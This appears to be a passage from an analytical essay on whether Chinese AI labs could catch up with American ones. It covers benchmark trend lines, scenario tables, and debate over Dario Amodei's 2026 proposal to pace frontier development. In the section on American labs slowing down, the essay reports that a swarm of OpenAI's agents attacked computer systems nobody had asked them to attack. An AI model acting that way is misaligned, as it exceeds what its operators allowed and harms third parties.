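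In the model, the follower never speeds up, which is probably too pessimistic about China. If AI starts to accelerate research once models reach a certain level, Chinese labs should get the same speedup when their own models reach that level. They would then repeat the American path about seven months later. The gap in points would grow for a while, but both lags would stay at about seven months. Chinese labs would probably get a smaller speedup, because they have fewer chips to run AI researchers and their experiments. The most likely result is between the two cases, with a forward lag that grows more slowly than in the tables.

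### Forecasts of overtaking

Clément Delangue's forecast is much more favourable to China, which he said could dominate the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. The earlier date now looks very unlikely, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still several months behind in early December. Catching up in 2027 would be difficult too. To close an 8-point gap within a year, a Chinese lab would have to gain 22 points if the leader gained 14, or 36 if the leader gained 28.

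None of the Chinese labs was improving that fast on the ECI in July. On scaling01's trend lines, Z.ai gains 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic (25 if Mythos Preview is included). At those rates, Z.ai would need about four years to close an 8-point gap with OpenAI and would never catch Anthropic. This is why scaling01's ECI trend lines for the US and China don't cross.

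On the Artificial Analysis index, the trend lines are projected to cross in late 2027, and Moonshot's line passes Anthropic's in February 2027. The index has a maximum of 100, so the lines could converge simply because a leader near the top has less room to improve. scaling01 tried to correct for this ceiling and still found that Moonshot and Z.ai had improved faster at their peak. The forecast therefore can't be dismissed as an effect of the ceiling, but it may apply only to the coding and agent tasks that dominate the index.

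Lambert predicted in February 2026 that the best open models would most likely remain six to nine months behind the best closed ones. He thought open models could win only through a fundamental discovery, such as a hundredfold cut in training costs, and that such a discovery was most likely to come from China. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have since come within six months of the best closed models on public indexes. On private tests, open models were eight to ten months behind, so his range still describes unfamiliar work fairly well.

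The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that technological leads in AI erode quickly. He says that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. In his view, it makes no sense for governments to drop safety rules to win the race, because they would be giving up lasting safety for a brief advantage.

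Those percentages come from Arena scores, whose zero is arbitrary, so their size means little. The gap did shrink, but Stanford's later figures show that it grew again over the next thirteen months, from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. Abiri chose a period in which China was catching up, and someone who chose the next one could have argued the opposite.

Abiri's argument is stronger for individual advances. Chinese labs matched o1 in seven months and GPT-5 in eight, so a company or government that sacrificed safety for either model gained less than a year of exclusive use. But OpenAI and its American rivals had made further advances by then, so the United States stayed ahead even though each advantage was temporary. Abiri's evidence is therefore compatible with Chinese labs never overtaking American ones. Whether it supports his policy depends on what a government could do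 with a lead of a few months, and on whether AI-driven research makes future leads last longer than past ones.

### If American labs slowed down

American companies could also shrink their lead by choosing to slow down. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside the labs, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He says coordinated pacing needn't end the United States' lead.

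Amodei's claim depends on how fast China moves and how fast the American labs would otherwise have moved. The table again starts from an 8-point American lead and shows the position after a year.

| American points per year | Chinese points per year | Gap after a year | Forward lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 | 22 | 18.9 months |
| 14 | 14 | 8 | 6.9 months |
| 7 | 14 | 1 | 0.9 months |
| 7 | 10 | 5 | 6.0 months |
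| 7 | 7 | 8 | 13.7 months |

If the labs are now improving at 28 points a year, they could halve their pace and their 8-point lead over China would stop growing but not shrink. If they slowed to 7 points a year while China continued at 14, they would lose nearly all of that lead in a year. If both countries slowed to 7, the 8-point lead would equal almost 14 months of progress.

China might also slow down unintentionally, because a lab that learns from the leaders' products and methods has less to learn when the leaders release fewer new ones. The fourth row of the table allows for this. Anyone who believes, like Bessent, that China can only follow therefore has less reason to worry about the leaders slowing down. But even a lab that only imitates could catch up if the leaders waited long enough.

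In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on safety. The United States' lead is much shorter than two years, and six months would use up most or all of it. He therefore combines his plan to pace AI development with tighter chip controls and action against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

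The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Alberto thinks the plan needn't end Western dominance because China is too far behind, as he argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times saw the plan as an attack on China and called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. That reaction makes the outcome in the last row of the table look unlikely for now, since Beijing has little reason to join a slowdown that comes with stricter controls on its chips.

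A company could also release models more slowly without developing them more slowly. Public rankings would then show China catching up while the real gap stayed the same or grew. scaling01 suspected in July that this explained much of Kimi K3's success, because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be holding back stronger models. Both companies released better models within two months, and GPT-6 Astra's first ECI score was almost 9 points above K3's. Evaluators with the access Amodei proposes could tell whether an American lab had slowed development. They couldn't check this at Chinese labs unless Beijing let them in.
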